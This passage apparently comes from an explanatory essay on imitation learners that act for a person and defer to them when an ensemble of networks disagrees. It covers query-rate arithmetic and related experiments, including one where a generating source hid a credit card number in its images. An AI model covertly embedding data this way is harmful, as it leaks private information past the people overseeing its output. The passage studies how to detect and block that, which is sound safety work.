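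With only eight networks, the designer can also keep all of them permanently. The probability that the imitator takes an action by itself is then never higher than the lowest probability that any of the networks gives it, even if no network matches the person. So the imitator is very unlikely to take a harmful action by itself if at least one network gives that action a very low probability at that moment, and it can be a different network each time. Cohen and colleagues think it plausible that the imitator stays safe if the best approximation in the class rarely causes harm, but they don't prove it.

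The hybrid doesn't meet the assumption that the person's exact policy is in the class, so queries aren't guaranteed to become rare. The networks may also share mistakes, in which case the imitator won't query when it should. In the economic games, the fine-tuned models of Park and colleagues predicted the same answer for almost everyone. Several networks with this fault could agree closely while capturing little about the individual. Training them on different data or from different starting models should help, but no theorem establishes how much.

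Researchers have tested similar rules in experiments. Cohen and colleagues describe an imitator by Menda and colleagues (2019) that hands control to the demonstrator when the members of an ensemble disagree enough or when the imitator's action differs too much from the demonstrator's. This rule made the imitator more robust. Zhang and Cho (2017) trained a separate predictor of the imitator's errors and asked for help when the predicted error was high. Hoque and colleagues (2021) changed that method so that the demonstrator stays in control until the predicted error falls below a lower threshold. The demonstrator then handles more steps in total but is interrupted less often. All these experiments used environments that restart.

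Kalai and colleagues tested their consensus method on image generation. Two of their three sources were ordinary, and the third hid a credit card number in its images. Picking a source at random would release a hidden number a third of the time. The consensus method released none in 30 trials. It abstained in 37 percent of trials when allowed one attempt and in none when allowed four. However, the two ordinary sources were the same model, so their output distributions were identical. The method would abstain more often with separately trained imitators, because their distributions would differ.

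### Where a small class could be enough

The hybrid is most promising for short decisions with few options. For a yes-or-no answer, two networks that usually agree also have overlapping forecasts, so the imitator can act often.

Some of these tasks are narrow enough for an exact mixture. Suppose a manager handles ten kinds of request and has a usual yes-or-no answer to each, which they give 90 percent of the time. There are 1,024 possible policies, so K is 10. Each answer gives an average of 2.5 bits of evidence about the usual answer to that kind of request. If α is again a thousandth of the prior weight, the imitator needs 20 bits, or about eight answers, for each kind. It would therefore ask about 80 times and then handle nearly everything itself. A computer could update all 1,024 weights in well under a second.

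People can't always state their own habits, so even a manager with habits this simple may not be able to write them down in a few minutes. The travel agent in Cohen and colleagues' example chooses by intuition and couldn't list the probabilities she uses. A predictor that learned them from a few hundred answers would save her a lot of work.

The stronger objection is that real requests rarely all fit into ten kinds. The manager may refuse a routine request because of something a colleague said that morning, and no policy in the class can represent this. Adding more facts to the class makes it more realistic, but also raises K and therefore the number of queries.

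For broader work, the usefulness of an imitator depends on its measured accuracy. One that matches most of a person's survey answers could draft replies for that person to check, where a mistake would do little harm. Letting it commit money or make promises on its own is much harder to justify, because the evidence from the economic games is discouraging and Centaur's behaviour drifted when it acted alone.
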